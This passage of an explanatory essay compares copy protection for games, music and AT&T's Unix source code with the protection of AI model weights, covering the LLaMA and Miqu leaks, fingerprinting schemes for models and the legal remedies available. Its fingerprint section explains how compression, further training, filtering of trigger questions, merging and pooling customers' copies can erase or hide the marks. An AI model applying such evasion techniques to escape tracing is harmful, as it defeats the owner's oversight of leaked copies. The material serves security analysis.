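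Volckmann estimates that a game cracked in its first week loses about 20 per cent of its total revenue. The loss shrinks the longer the protection lasts, and is close to zero after twelve weeks because the game has made nearly all its sales by then. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* reports that Denuvo protected an average of 15 per cent of revenue across all the games studied, with a median of 20 per cent. The median may be higher than the average because most games kept their protection through the weeks of heaviest sales and a smaller number lost it early.

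Reviews and player numbers are an imperfect substitute for sales figures. If the people who would have bought the game but used the crack instead are also the most likely to write reviews, the estimate exaggerates the loss. KitGuru notes that Denuvo usually survives the first twelve weeks, so relatively few games can provide direct evidence about very early cracks.

A more basic limit is that every game in the study had Denuvo, and paying customers received the protected version whether or not pirates had cracked it. The comparison therefore measures the value of uncracked protection relative to cracked protection, and leaves out any sales lost because buyers dislike Denuvo. KitGuru goes too far in concluding that such games would earn 20 per cent less without DRM, since removing it might win back some of those buyers. The 20 per cent figure also does not account for the fees that publishers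 pay for Denuvo.

It is unclear how many buyers Denuvo drives away. Players often complain that it makes games run badly, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* says that the companies involved usually dismiss such complaints. Volckmann accepts that Denuvo can have negative technical side effects and sees "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", meaning for more than three months. Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix have removed it from games some months after launch, according to TechSpot, although KitGuru thinks most publishers that do so wait about a year.

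### Why both results can be true

Zhang found that removing a lock increased sales. Volckmann found that sales fell when a lock was broken, which measures the benefit of keeping unlocked copies out of circulation. Zhang's result is closer to a measure of how much a lock reduces sales once it can no longer keep those copies out.

Suppose free unlocked copies reduce a product's sales by a share *d*, and copy protection drives away a share *c* of buyers, either because it annoys them or because they never hear of the product. Let *F* be the share of the product's lifetime sales made before the first unlocked copy appears. Copy protection then adds roughly *d* × *F* − *c* to sales.

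For a new game whose protection lasts twelve weeks, *F* is close to 1. With Volckmann's figure of 20 per cent for *d*, Denuvo pays for itself if lost customers and fees cost the publisher less than about a fifth of sales. If pirates crack the game when it has made half its sales, the benefit falls to 10 per cent. If they crack it on the first day, the publisher has annoyed its customers without any benefit. The publisher cannot know beforehand when the game will be cracked, so it has to decide based on the average benefit.

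For an album that has been on sale for years on unprotected CDs, *F* is practically zero when the locked download appears, leaving only the lost sales. Zhang's 10 per cent rise implies that the locks had reduced a typical EMI album's digital sales by about 9 per cent. The loss was larger for little-known music. Low sales seem to matter more than age, because little-known albums from after 1992 gained nearly as much as older ones.

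The formula also suggests why the copy protection on Sony BMG's discs was a poor trade-off. The songs reached file-sharing networks by release day, so the protection could prevent only some casual copying between friends, yet it did unusually serious harm to customers by installing a rootkit on their computers.

Confidential weights are at first more like a new game than an old album, because no unlocked copy exists until somebody steals or leaks one. A lock that holds until the developer releases a better model could protect most of the weights' commercial value, even if an attacker breaks it later. The developer could then relax the lock, as games publishers do, to make the model easier for customers to use. This approach only suits a developer worried about sales, because the danger that someone will use the model to build a weapon continues after customers have moved to its successor.

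## Unix source code under AT&T's confidential licences

The source code of Unix was much closer to confidential weights than spreadsheets or songs, which were never secret because anyone could buy a copy. Unix is an operating system, the program that manages a computer and runs other programs. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, began writing it in 1969. Source code is the text of a program that programmers write and read. For about twenty years AT&T gave the source code to universities, government agencies and companies that promised to keep it confidential. AT&T put no technical lock on the code, so its confidentiality depended entirely on the licence and the people who signed it.

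### What the licences allowed

Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Ken Thompson, describes an early licence in Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices*. It was issued in December 1974 to the Catholic university in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, which paid a $150 administrative fee and no royalties. Staff and students could use the code for "educational and academic purposes only", and could not disclose the software "or methods and concepts utilized therein" to anyone else. Ritchie found the ban on disclosing concepts peculiar, because a journal had already published them. The ban also made some university lawyers uneasy. Doug McIlroy, another Bell Labs researcher, recalls in *System Economics* (2017) that MIT's lawyers thought a university could not adequately protect a trade secret, and forbade the use of Unix there.

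Universities could also change the code. Berkeley's 1985 licence, which Judge Dickinson Debevoise quoted in *UNIX System Laboratories, Inc. v. Berkeley Software Design, Inc.* (1993), treated any version containing AT&T's code as confidential, but AT&T claimed no ownership of the parts Berkeley wrote itself, which Berkeley could give to anyone. Berkeley's duty of secrecy also ended for any information that someone else made public. Programmers who needed to see AT&T's code signed the University of California's *Agreement for Access to Proprietary UNIX Software*, which repeated these terms.

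Teaching licences stayed cheap, at $400 in 1983 and $800 in 1984, but the price of other licences rose steeply as Unix became a commercial product. According to Debevoise, a licence cost around $200,000 by the time Berkeley decided to do without AT&T's code, and only the largest users could afford one.

### Lions' commentary and the photocopiers

John Lions, who taught at the University of New South Wales, wrote a line-by-line explanation of the Unix kernel, the core of the system, for his students. A notice in his *UNIX 6th Edition Commentary* (1977) limited its circulation to holders of a licence from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm. Ritchie believed that the early licence permitted Lions to teach from the code. AT&T changed the terms with the next edition of Unix. According to a 1990 post in the online discussion *Lions commentary*, licensees could no longer show the source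 code to people without a licence or tell them how it worked. Bell Labs invited Lions to work there, partly out of admiration and partly, according to McIlroy, because the lawyers wanted his work back in-house.

The book still spread through photocopies. Publishers Weekly (1999) describes barely legible fifth- and sixth-generation copies that became prized heirlooms. In *Lion's Commentary on UNIX 6th Edition* (1997), the programmer Erik Fair says he had been reading a photocopy since 1981. He bought a legal copy after the Santa Cruz Operation, which by then owned the code, allowed publication in 1996. The licence for that edition still restricted the code to educational use.

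The code itself was not much harder to find. According to Salon (2000), Ritchie observed that anyone who wanted to work on Unix could usually get the source one way or another. The licences therefore failed to keep curious programmers from reading the code, but they had more effect on organisations. A photocopy was of little use to a computer manufacturer because AT&T could easily identify and sue the company, and AT&T was able to raise its prices while the photocopies circulated.

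### What AT&T gained by sharing

Unix benefited greatly from licensed copying. Marshall Kirk McKusick, one of the Berkeley programmers, describes in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (1999) how graduate students learned the source code and began to improve it. Over the next ten years Berkeley added a faster file system, the networking code that connected Unix machines to the early internet, and virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the machine physically has. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose Unix as the common system for its research centres and paid for much of this work.

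Until 1989, everyone who wanted Berkeley's version of Unix needed an AT&T source licence. Berkeley shipped nearly 150 copies of its October 1980 release. Its 1983 release went to more than 1,000 licensed sites within 18 months, and most computer manufacturers preferred it to AT&T's commercial version, which had no networking. AT&T then added Berkeley's improvements to its product. Technical protection that kept people from reading the code would have prevented most of this.

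### Unix without AT&T's code

As licences became more expensive, companies that made networking products for PCs asked Berkeley for its networking code on its own. Berkeley and its contributors had written all of it, so in June 1989 they released it for anyone to copy and change. Keith Bostic, a Berkeley programmer, then asked volunteers to rewrite the Unix utilities, the small programs that come with the system, using only their published descriptions. The volunteers' only reward was having their names listed beside their programs. Within 18 months they had replaced nearly all the important ones.

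Bostic, McKusick and their colleague Mike Karels went through the rest of the system file by file, taking out AT&T's code. Only six kernel files were too difficult to replace quickly, so Berkeley left those out and published everything else in June 1991 as Networking Release 2, or Net2. Within six months Bill Jolitz had written replacements for the six missing files and put a complete system online for free.

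The three Berkeley programmers also founded Berkeley Software Design (BSDi), which offered its own completed version for $995. It advertised a 99 per cent discount on AT&T's price and gave its telephone number as 1-800-ITS-UNIX.

### The lawsuit

Unix System Laboratories (USL), the AT&T subsidiary that by then owned Unix, sued BSDi in April 1992 and added the university as a defendant in July. In its complaint, USL argued that Berkeley was allowed to share work derived from Unix only with other licensees, but had given a system based on Unix to the whole world. USL asked the court to stop BSDi's distribution until the trial.

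Debevoise refused in March 1993. He thought USL would probably fail to defend its copyright, because AT&T had sent the disputed version to thousands of licensees without a copyright notice. American law still required a notice when AT&T released that version in 1978. Tech Monitor explains that AT&T had removed it on the advice of its lawyers, who feared that a notice would imply general circulation and so weaken the claim to a trade secret.

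The trade secret claim was little more successful. An expert hired by USL spent more than 400 hours looking for AT&T's code in Net2. Excluding comments and shared definitions, the overlap was 56 lines in the kernel and 130 lines out of 1.3 million elsewhere. File and function names could not be secret, because AT&T had distributed the object code, the machine-readable version of Unix, without forbidding recipients to pass it on, and anyone could print the names from it.

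However, Debevoise left open the possibility that Unix still contained secrets. He pointed out that writing an operating system from textbooks is long and uncertain work, whereas a programmer who downloads a complete system is almost sure to succeed. The way the code fitted together might therefore still be secret even if every piece had appeared in print. But USL had not shown enough to justify an injunction. An injunction would hardly have recovered the code anyway, since Bostic had heard that tens of thousands of people had copied Net2 from a single online archive.

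The university countersued, claiming that USL had used Berkeley's code without giving credit. Novell, a software company, then bought USL, and its chief executive said he would rather compete in the marketplace than in court. The parties settled on 4 February 1994. According to McKusick, Berkeley removed three of Net2's 18,000 files and changed some others slightly, and anyone could freely distribute the result, called 4.4BSD-Lite. BSDi (1994) agreed to switch to it. The settlement stayed confidential until Jones (2004), in *The 1994 USL-Regents of UCal Settlement Agreement*, published a copy obtained under California's public records law. Under the settlement, USL kept its right to sue licensees who broke their agreements, but promised not to sue anyone for using methods in the disputed files that had become public through no act of the university.

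The case did slow the free version down. Berkeley stopped distributing Net2 during the case, and the projects based on Net2 had to start again from the new release. Meanwhile, Linux was growing. Linus Torvalds had begun writing this Unix-like kernel in 1991, and programmers around the world developed it under the GNU General Public License. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* (2025) explains that this licence allows everyone to distribute and develop the software freely. McKusick estimated in 1999 that about half the utilities packaged with Linux came from Berkeley.

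### Muffett's argument against guarding weights

Alec Muffett, a security engineer who began working with Unix machines in 1985, believes that AI developers are repeating AT&T's mistake. His essay *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* responds to RAND's 2024 report, which predicts that protection will become more important as models become more capable. Muffett expects it to become less important. He says he has watched attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography, and ripped music and films all fail, and he considers Unix the closest comparison.

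In his account, AT&T had to give universities the source code for research, and the universities largely ignored the legal restrictions. Programmers secretly copied the code and hoarded it, which gave them influence. This "massive and pointless hassle" lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux became a credible replacement. Secret code then lost its value, and companies that sold Unix had to compete on transparency and capability, but they started too late and most of their versions died out.

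Muffett concedes that RAND's recommendations, such as strict access controls and programmes against insider threats, might suit a personnel database, but he thinks they are useless for frontier models. He argues that a developer should give its work away as widely as possible and stay ahead by innovating faster, and that one that depends on politicians and lawyers to protect its lead will lose.

The comparisons with music and cryptography are weak because neither case involved a secret. Governments that restricted cryptography were trying to contain methods that researchers had already published and that a competent programmer could implement from the description.

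Unix is a better example, but its history supports only part of the argument. The copies spread much as Muffett says, but AT&T could still charge high prices after years of illicit copying. It was undercut by software that other people had written. If leaked copies had undercut AT&T, Net2 should have contained more than a few hundred lines of its code. AT&T's other problems included its prices and the long quarrels among Unix companies that Peter Salus describes in USENIX's magazine.

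The copies probably helped AT&T's competitors indirectly. A generation of programmers learned how an operating system worked from Lions's book or licensed source code, and the people who led Berkeley's rewrite had worked with AT&T's code for years. Tech Insider's *USL Lawsuit Targets UC At Berkeley, BSDI* reports that USL took this seriously enough to ask the court to stop BSDi from developing systems with programmers who knew the source. AT&T had also made the rewrite easier by letting Berkeley publish its own additions. A stricter licence might have delayed Berkeley, but it would not have bound Torvalds, who wrote his own kernel.

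RAND advises developers to keep few copies of their weights, on monitored machines, and to reduce the number of people with access. AT&T did nearly the opposite when it sent its source code to thousands of licensees, many of which let students read it. The fate of Lions's book supports RAND's advice and suggests that a licence alone may not keep weights confidential if a developer sends them to many universities.

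### How far weights resemble Unix

Bostic's volunteers could replace Unix because it consisted of hundreds of small programs, each of which one person could rewrite and test alone. Volunteers can't each contribute a few thousand numbers to a set of weights in the same way, so one organisation normally has to pay for the whole training run.

Open-weight models still offer a free alternative to closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best are only about six months behind, which is good evidence for Muffett's view. But the supply depends on companies continuing to pay for training and publish the results, and Astral Codex Ten doubts that this can last. The models' licences are also sometimes less generous than Linux's. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use Llama 4, and The Regulatory Review notes that Meta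 can refuse.

Stolen weights are more immediately useful than a photocopy of Unix source code. In Debevoise's terms, the thief has downloaded the complete system and does not need to write one from textbooks. AT&T could distribute the version of Unix that ran and keep the readable source secret, whereas the weights an AI developer needs to keep secret are the version that runs. Source code was more valuable over time because its users could keep improving every part of it. Someone with only the weights can adjust them but, as Lawfare points out, cannot retrain the model without the training data. A stolen model is therefore likely to fall behind unless the thief can build a successor.

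Computing power limited the use of Unix at first too. Three Berkeley departments had to pool their money to buy their first Unix machine, yet by 1992 Jolitz's version ran on a PC. Muffett sees the same thing happening with AI, citing people who run 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs. Such a model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than an ordinary PC's memory, so it will run slowly or need heavy compression. That may be enough for a hobbyist or a criminal with a single target, but not for a service with a million customers. The largest models are also growing. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* puts Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters.

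The comparison is weakest on potential harm. An illicit copy of Unix might cost AT&T a sale, but it was not a weapon. Muffett's essay does not discuss how people might use a dangerous model. Lawrence Lessig, who founded Creative Commons and once sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation, has long been on Muffett's side in arguments about openness. Yet in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compares open weights to a bomb that developers give away without necessarily having a way to defuse it.

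Tech Policy Press replies that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people who worry Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were never among them. Those people can use strong open models from companies mostly beyond the US government's reach. This is a good answer where open models already have the dangerous ability. Where only a closed model has it, keeping the weights secret can deny it to attackers until an open model catches up. A six-month delay would be of little use to a company hoping to own an operating system for decades, but it could be long enough to repair software flaws that the closed model had found.

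## Leaks of licensed weights: Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu

Two AI developers lost control of confidential weights they had given to chosen recipients, and much faster than Lions's book, which took years to spread by photocopier. Meta began offering its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later anyone could download it. Mistral, a French developer, gave a model to a few early customers, and in January 2024 an employee of one of them posted it online. Neither model had technical protection to stop unauthorized people from running it, but Mistral's had a hidden watermark.

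### Who could get LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out the terms, which SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the same day. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. Academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society could apply for access, and Meta would decide each case separately. Meta restricted access to prevent misuse, but it wanted outsiders to study why such models invent facts or produce toxic text, which few could do because training a large model was expensive.

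Approved applicants received a link and downloaded the weights to their own machines. From then on, Meta relied on the licence and its choice of recipients.

### From application form to torrent in a week

Someone on the anonymous message board 4chan soon posted the weights as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse* dates the post to 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts it on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, someone then mocked the application process by proposing to add the torrent link to LLaMA's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

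A developer who calls himself shawwn told The Verge on 6 March how the copies spread. He had started the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. The files that had already arrived included the private download link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked and delivered 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which would take about 18 minutes to download at that speed.

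He published the link, and Meta shut it down within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had put a full copy on a storage service that did not charge for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people got the model that way.

Many early users thought LLaMA was poor, but shawwn blamed the code Meta supplied for running it, which picked words too randomly and did not discourage repetition. After he changed these settings, he judged the largest model close to OpenAI's GPT-3. People who copy weights may lack the owner's know-how, but here one experienced outsider supplied enough of it within days.

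### The takedown notices

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models. It was already asking websites to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero passed on one such request and asked both Meta and the page's owner to respond in public.

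On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against shawwn's project, which contained his download script. GitHub applied the notice to the project and every copy other users had made of it, 403 repositories in all. Meta's agent had looked at only some of these and stated a belief that all or most infringed.

GitHub acted on the takedown notice, although it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights at all. The notice had no effect on the torrent. The licence probably had more effect on companies, as AT&T's licence had.

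### The senators' questions and Meta's open releases

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). Blumenthal was the Democratic chair of the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used. They also asked whether it had considered giving researchers an API or letting them run the model in a "sandbox" on Meta's own systems.

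In their letter, the senators conceded that some research is easier with a full model than with a closed one. They offered little evidence of harm. LLaMA would write a message asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do, and people had used LLaMA to automate Tinder conversations. The senators mostly warned of what spammers and criminals might do later. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but restated Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

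Meta then went further in the direction the senators disliked by releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 for commercial use as well as research. According to Meta (2024), people downloaded Llama 3 more than 1.2 million times within a week of its 2024 release and published over 600 models derived from it.

Some users believe that the leak caused this change, and one wrote on Hugging Face that Llama 2 would not exist without it. The leak did come first, but Meta also had other reasons. It had shared earlier models with researchers, and the senators noted in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. The leak may have made the decision easier, since Meta could no longer keep LLaMA secret.

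### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The files were quantised, meaning that someone had compressed the model by storing its numbers with fewer digits so that it would run on cheaper machines. Users noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format. VentureBeat reports a guess that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

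Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and called the file a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. It had finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, four months before the leak.

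Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the file. Mensch commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign that the company planned to have the file taken down. Mensch did not name the customer or the employee in his public explanation.

One Hugging Face user called for the model's removal in a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. The page was still online in November 2025. Within days of the leak, someone had also converted the model back to an uncompressed format, which made it easier to train further but could not restore the precision lost in compression.

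Mensch did not explain how Mistral knew where the file came from. Mistral may have identified the source from the watermark, only one customer may have had that version, or the employee may have admitted leaking it.

### How a fingerprint identifies a customer

Meta had a crude way to trace the LLaMA leak. The torrent contained a link, and shawwn thought each approved applicant had received a different one, so Meta could look up whose it was. But a more careful leaker would have deleted the link. A fingerprint is harder to remove because it is part of the weights.

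One common method gives each customer's copy a set of secret questions with unusual answers. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, describe how it works:

1. The owner chooses a different set of questions and answers for each customer and keeps the list secret.
2. It trains each copy a little further, until the copy gives the chosen answers while otherwise behaving as before.
3. When a suspicious model appears, the owner asks it the questions from every customer's set.
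4. If the model gives many of the answers on one customer's list and almost none on the others, it probably came from that customer's copy.

The owner must also consider how often an innocent customer would match by chance. Suppose a copy without a particular mark has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the expected answer. The owner asks 20 questions from each list and accuses a customer only if at least five answers match. The chance that an innocent customer reaches five matches is about 20!/(5! × 15!) × 0.001⁵, or 1.5 in 100 billion. If the owner checks 1,000 customers, the chance of wrongly accusing any of them is about 1.5 in 100 million.

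The same rule still works when many of the marks are damaged. If half of them have stopped working, the chance that at least five of the 20 will match is still more than 99 per cent. These figures hold only if the accidental matches are independent, so the owner should avoid questions that other models are likely to answer in the same odd way.

A match shows which customer's copy leaked but not who posted it, since a burglar might have stolen it from the customer. The owner can still start by questioning one organisation instead of a thousand.

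### What can weaken the marks

Compression rounds off the numbers in a model, which would erase a watermark hidden in their last digits. A watermark in the model's behaviour survives if the rounded model still gives the secret answer. Mensch said Miqu was both compressed and watermarked, but he didn't say whether the watermark still worked.

Further training can overwrite the secret answers. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B. They put in different numbers of fingerprints, then trained each marked model on a public set of about 50,000 instructions, as an ordinary customer might:

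| Fingerprints put in | Still working afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98 per cent |
| 256 | 254 | 99 per cent |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70 per cent |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47 per cent |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26 per cent |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14 per cent |

An owner who only wants to trace a leak needs a few dozen marks, and with that many, nearly all survived the training in this test. That training was not intended to remove the marks, so someone who tried to erase them might remove more. Several of the researchers work for the Sentient Foundation, which is developing the scheme.

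The instructions that a service adds to its users' questions can also stop fingerprints from working. In the same study, only 47 per cent of the fingerprints in one version of the model worked under such instructions. Including similar instructions when training in the fingerprints raised this to 98 per cent. The same remedy worked in another version but lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks from 0.55 to 0.46. Using random strings of characters as the questions that trigger the fingerprints does little harm to the model, but a suspicious operator can filter them out. Natural-sounding questions are harder to spot but reduce the model's quality more, although the researchers could limit the loss for up to about 1,000 fingerprints.

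Merging means averaging the weights of two or more models. Cong and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Cheng and colleagues, found that one kind of fingerprint survived every merge that left the model useful. Customers who pool their copies have a stronger attack. They can put each question to all the copies and withhold the answer when the copies disagree, so a secret answer built into only one copy never appears. This automates the comparison that exposed the mark on Sony BMG's discs, but repeating it for every question multiplies the cost of running the model by the number of copies.

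The proposed defence gives each mark to a carefully chosen group of copies, so that all the conspirators share some marks. The owner can then narrow down the suspects over several rounds. The number of marks required grows slowly with the number of customers but, in the worst case, with roughly the fourth power of the number of conspirators, so twice as many conspirators could require about 16 times as many marks.

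A model can sometimes be recognised even if no mark was planted in it. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) built a test that uses only a service's answers to check whether one model derives from another. According to Yuskeselieva's *Beyond the source code* (2026), the test's precision across more than 600 models was 90 to 95 per cent, so 5 to 10 per cent of the matches it reported were wrong. That is good enough to start an inquiry but not to justify an accusation, and the test cannot tell two customers' copies of the same model apart.

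Clues can also be much simpler. In March 2026, users of Cursor's coding model Composer 2 spotted references to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and Cursor confirmed that it had built on Kimi (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot called this an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI.

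### Fingerprints backed by a deposit

Cheng and colleagues also propose arranging the penalty for a breach in advance. The first version of their scheme, OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal), combines fingerprints with money held as security.

A company that wants to offer a model to the public signs a licence, pays a deposit and receives a copy of the weights marked to give secret answers to certain secret questions. It must get signed permission from a central platform for every question it puts to the model, so that the owner can charge for use. Testers pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions. If the service gives a secret answer and the platform has no record of permission for that question, the company has broken the licence and loses its deposit.

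If the company fails to get permission for a share α of its questions, each test has a chance α of catching it, and its chance of escaping *n* tests is (1 − α)ⁿ. A company that skips permission for only 1.4 per cent of its questions has less than one chance in a million of passing 1,024 tests. Each secret question works only once, because a company caught by one can train the model to stop answering it. The scheme therefore needs many more marks than tracing a leak does.

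Cheating stops being profitable when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the deposit, exceeds what the company would gain. A deposit could work well against a business that underreports its use of a model, because the gain is limited to unpaid fees and testers can query the service as members of the public. It would work less well against someone who runs the model privately, where testers cannot reach it.

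A leak is harder still to cover with a deposit. The customer would have to deposit roughly the value of the whole model, which no university could have done for LLaMA. In the Miqu case, the customer would have lost the money, not the employee who posted the file, but the customer would still have had a strong reason to limit which employees could copy it.

### What the leaks cost

Meta was not selling LLaMA, so the leak displaced no sales. The model was also fairly cheap to train by industry standards. Training the 65-billion-parameter version on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs roughly 150 trillion operations a second in training, so the run would have taken about a million chip-hours. That comes to about $2 million at the $2 an hour that shawwn gave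 for renting an A100, before salaries and failed attempts.

The leak also damaged Meta's reputation and left the company unable to decide who used the model. Meta had to answer to two senators, and its copyright notice later drew a charge of hypocrisy. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relays a Business Insider report that Meta was using copyright to protect its model while arguing against the law for everyone else. But the leak helped Meta by giving outside developers experience with one of its models just before the company decided that it wanted them to use one.

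Mistral had more to lose than Meta because it was selling access to its models. The Decoder reported that in tests by users, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest free model, and sometimes beat Mistral Medium, the better model it charged for. Someone with suitable hardware could therefore get something close to the paid product for free, though a company that did so would have had no licence or support. Mensch used the episode to advertise, saying that Mistral had made good progress since and that people should "stay tuned". His calm suggests that the loss was small, although he might have said the same about a larger one, since he couldn't get the file back.

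### What a lock would have changed

Encryption alone would have done little to protect LLaMA, because every approved researcher would have needed the key. Secure hardware was not realistic for a model of that size either. As late as 2024, Cheng and colleagues wrote that it was commercially available only for ordinary processors, not for the graphics chips that large models need.

The remaining options were the senators' suggestions, an API or a sandbox. An API would have kept the weights at Meta, but researchers studying the model's internals would have learned much less. In a sandbox, they could have run their own experiments on Meta's machines while Meta limited how much data could leave. The sandbox would probably have prevented the leak, but Meta would have needed to provide chips and staff for every project. That expense is hard to justify for a research model worth a few million dollars,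 given how little harm from the leak has been recorded.

Meta could also have approved fewer people. If, for illustration, each person with access had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the file, the probability of a leak would be about 5 per cent with ten people and over 99 per cent with 1,000. This is why careful vetting cannot secure a programme that hands out hundreds of copies, or one with a short list of customers if many of their employees can reach the file.

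Mistral had only a few customers and could have served them from its own machines, but that would have meant a slower start, and some customers may have wanted the model on their own premises. Technical protection would have had a good chance of preventing the leak, because the leaker seems to have been an enthusiast with ordinary access rather than a skilled attacker. The strongest argument for such protection is that Mistral took the risk of a leak when the model was new. The leak did little damage because it came four months later, but nothing in the arrangement guaranteed that delay.

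## What copyright, contract and trade secret law offer the owner of copied weights

Suppose a developer installs a confidential model on a customer's server, and an employee of the customer posts the weights online, as happened with Miqu. The developer cannot get the file back. Under American law, its legal position is strongest against the customer, weaker against the employee and very weak against a stranger who downloads the weights.

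### The customer who signed

The simplest claim is for breach of contract, because the customer promised to keep the weights confidential and they leaked. Depending on the contract's wording, the customer may be liable even if its managers didn't know that an employee planned to leak them. A court can also order the customer to stop using the model and delete its copies.

Getting money is harder, because the developer has to prove how much the leak cost it. Meta had no lost sales to claim for LLaMA. Mistral would have had to show which customers stopped paying for its service, or never started, because they could run Miqu instead. A contract can set the damages in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce a sum so far above the likely loss that it amounts to a punishment. The customer also has to be able to pay. If a leak destroys $500 million of value and the customer has $20 million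 in assets, the developer can recover at most 4 per cent of the loss.

Courts might also decline to enforce contracts over weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. Contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. If copyright law lets anyone copy weights, it might therefore override a contract that forbids copying them.

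Henderson and Lemley discuss the standard terms that developers attach to their models and outputs, such as bans on using a model to build a competitor. A confidentiality agreement negotiated with one customer is probably safer, because it rests on a promise to keep a secret, which copyright does not deal with. Henderson and Lemley think it would often be good if the standard terms were unenforceable, since they discourage research and restrict competition. They concede that developers would then have fewer tools against misuse, but they would rather legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Such a law could punish someone who misused a leaked model, but it would not compensate the developer.

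### The employee who posted the file

The employee has a contract with the customer but not with the developer, so the developer needs trade secret law, which can apply without a contract.

Under the federal definition, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. Confidential weights easily meet the value condition, since competitors who had them would not need to do their own training run. A trade secret does not need a human author, so it does not matter that a computer produced the weights.

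Trade secret law forbids people to acquire, disclose or use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly or is breaking a duty to keep it. This clearly covers an employee who posted the file knowing that his employer held it in confidence. The developer can claim its own losses and the employee's gains, and a court can award up to twice that amount on top if he acted wilfully and maliciously. However, hardly any employee could pay damages that match the value of a frontier model.

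The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is less useful here. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to open a file do not break that law by using the file for a forbidden purpose. The law is therefore better suited to cases against intruders than to cases against employees with ordinary access.

### The stranger who downloaded it

A stranger who downloads leaked weights has signed nothing and owes nobody a duty of secrecy. Trade secret law may still apply in the first hours or days after the leak if the stranger had reason to know that the file was leaked. For example, after Arthur Mensch confirmed where Miqu came from, a rival company that downloaded it would have found it hard to claim it didn't know.

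A trade secret claim weakens as copies spread, because the weights stop being secret. In 2004 a California appeals court rejected an injunction against Andrew Bunner, who had republished a program for unlocking DVDs. The information had already spread widely online, and the DVD industry had not shown that it was still secret when he posted it. The person who first publishes a secret remains liable for destroying it, but people who come across it later are largely free to use it. A developer may keep its secret if it gets the first copy taken down within an hour, but probably loses it once thousands of people are sharing the weights by torrent.

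Copyright would suit the developer much better. It applies to everybody, whether or not they signed a contract, and publication does not end it. In the United States, an owner who registered a work in time can claim up to $150,000 for wilful infringement without proving any loss.

### Whether weights have an author

Copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets a model's weights. Engineers prepare the data, choose the model's design and start the training. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers whether this control could make them authors. Unlike photographers, who also rely on a machine but have a fair idea of what the picture will look like, engineers cannot predict the weights and mostly cannot interpret them. According to the analysis, Ginsburg and Budiardjo, two scholars of authorship, would probably regard weights as "authorless".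 The expense of training does not help, at least in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone does not qualify a work for copyright.

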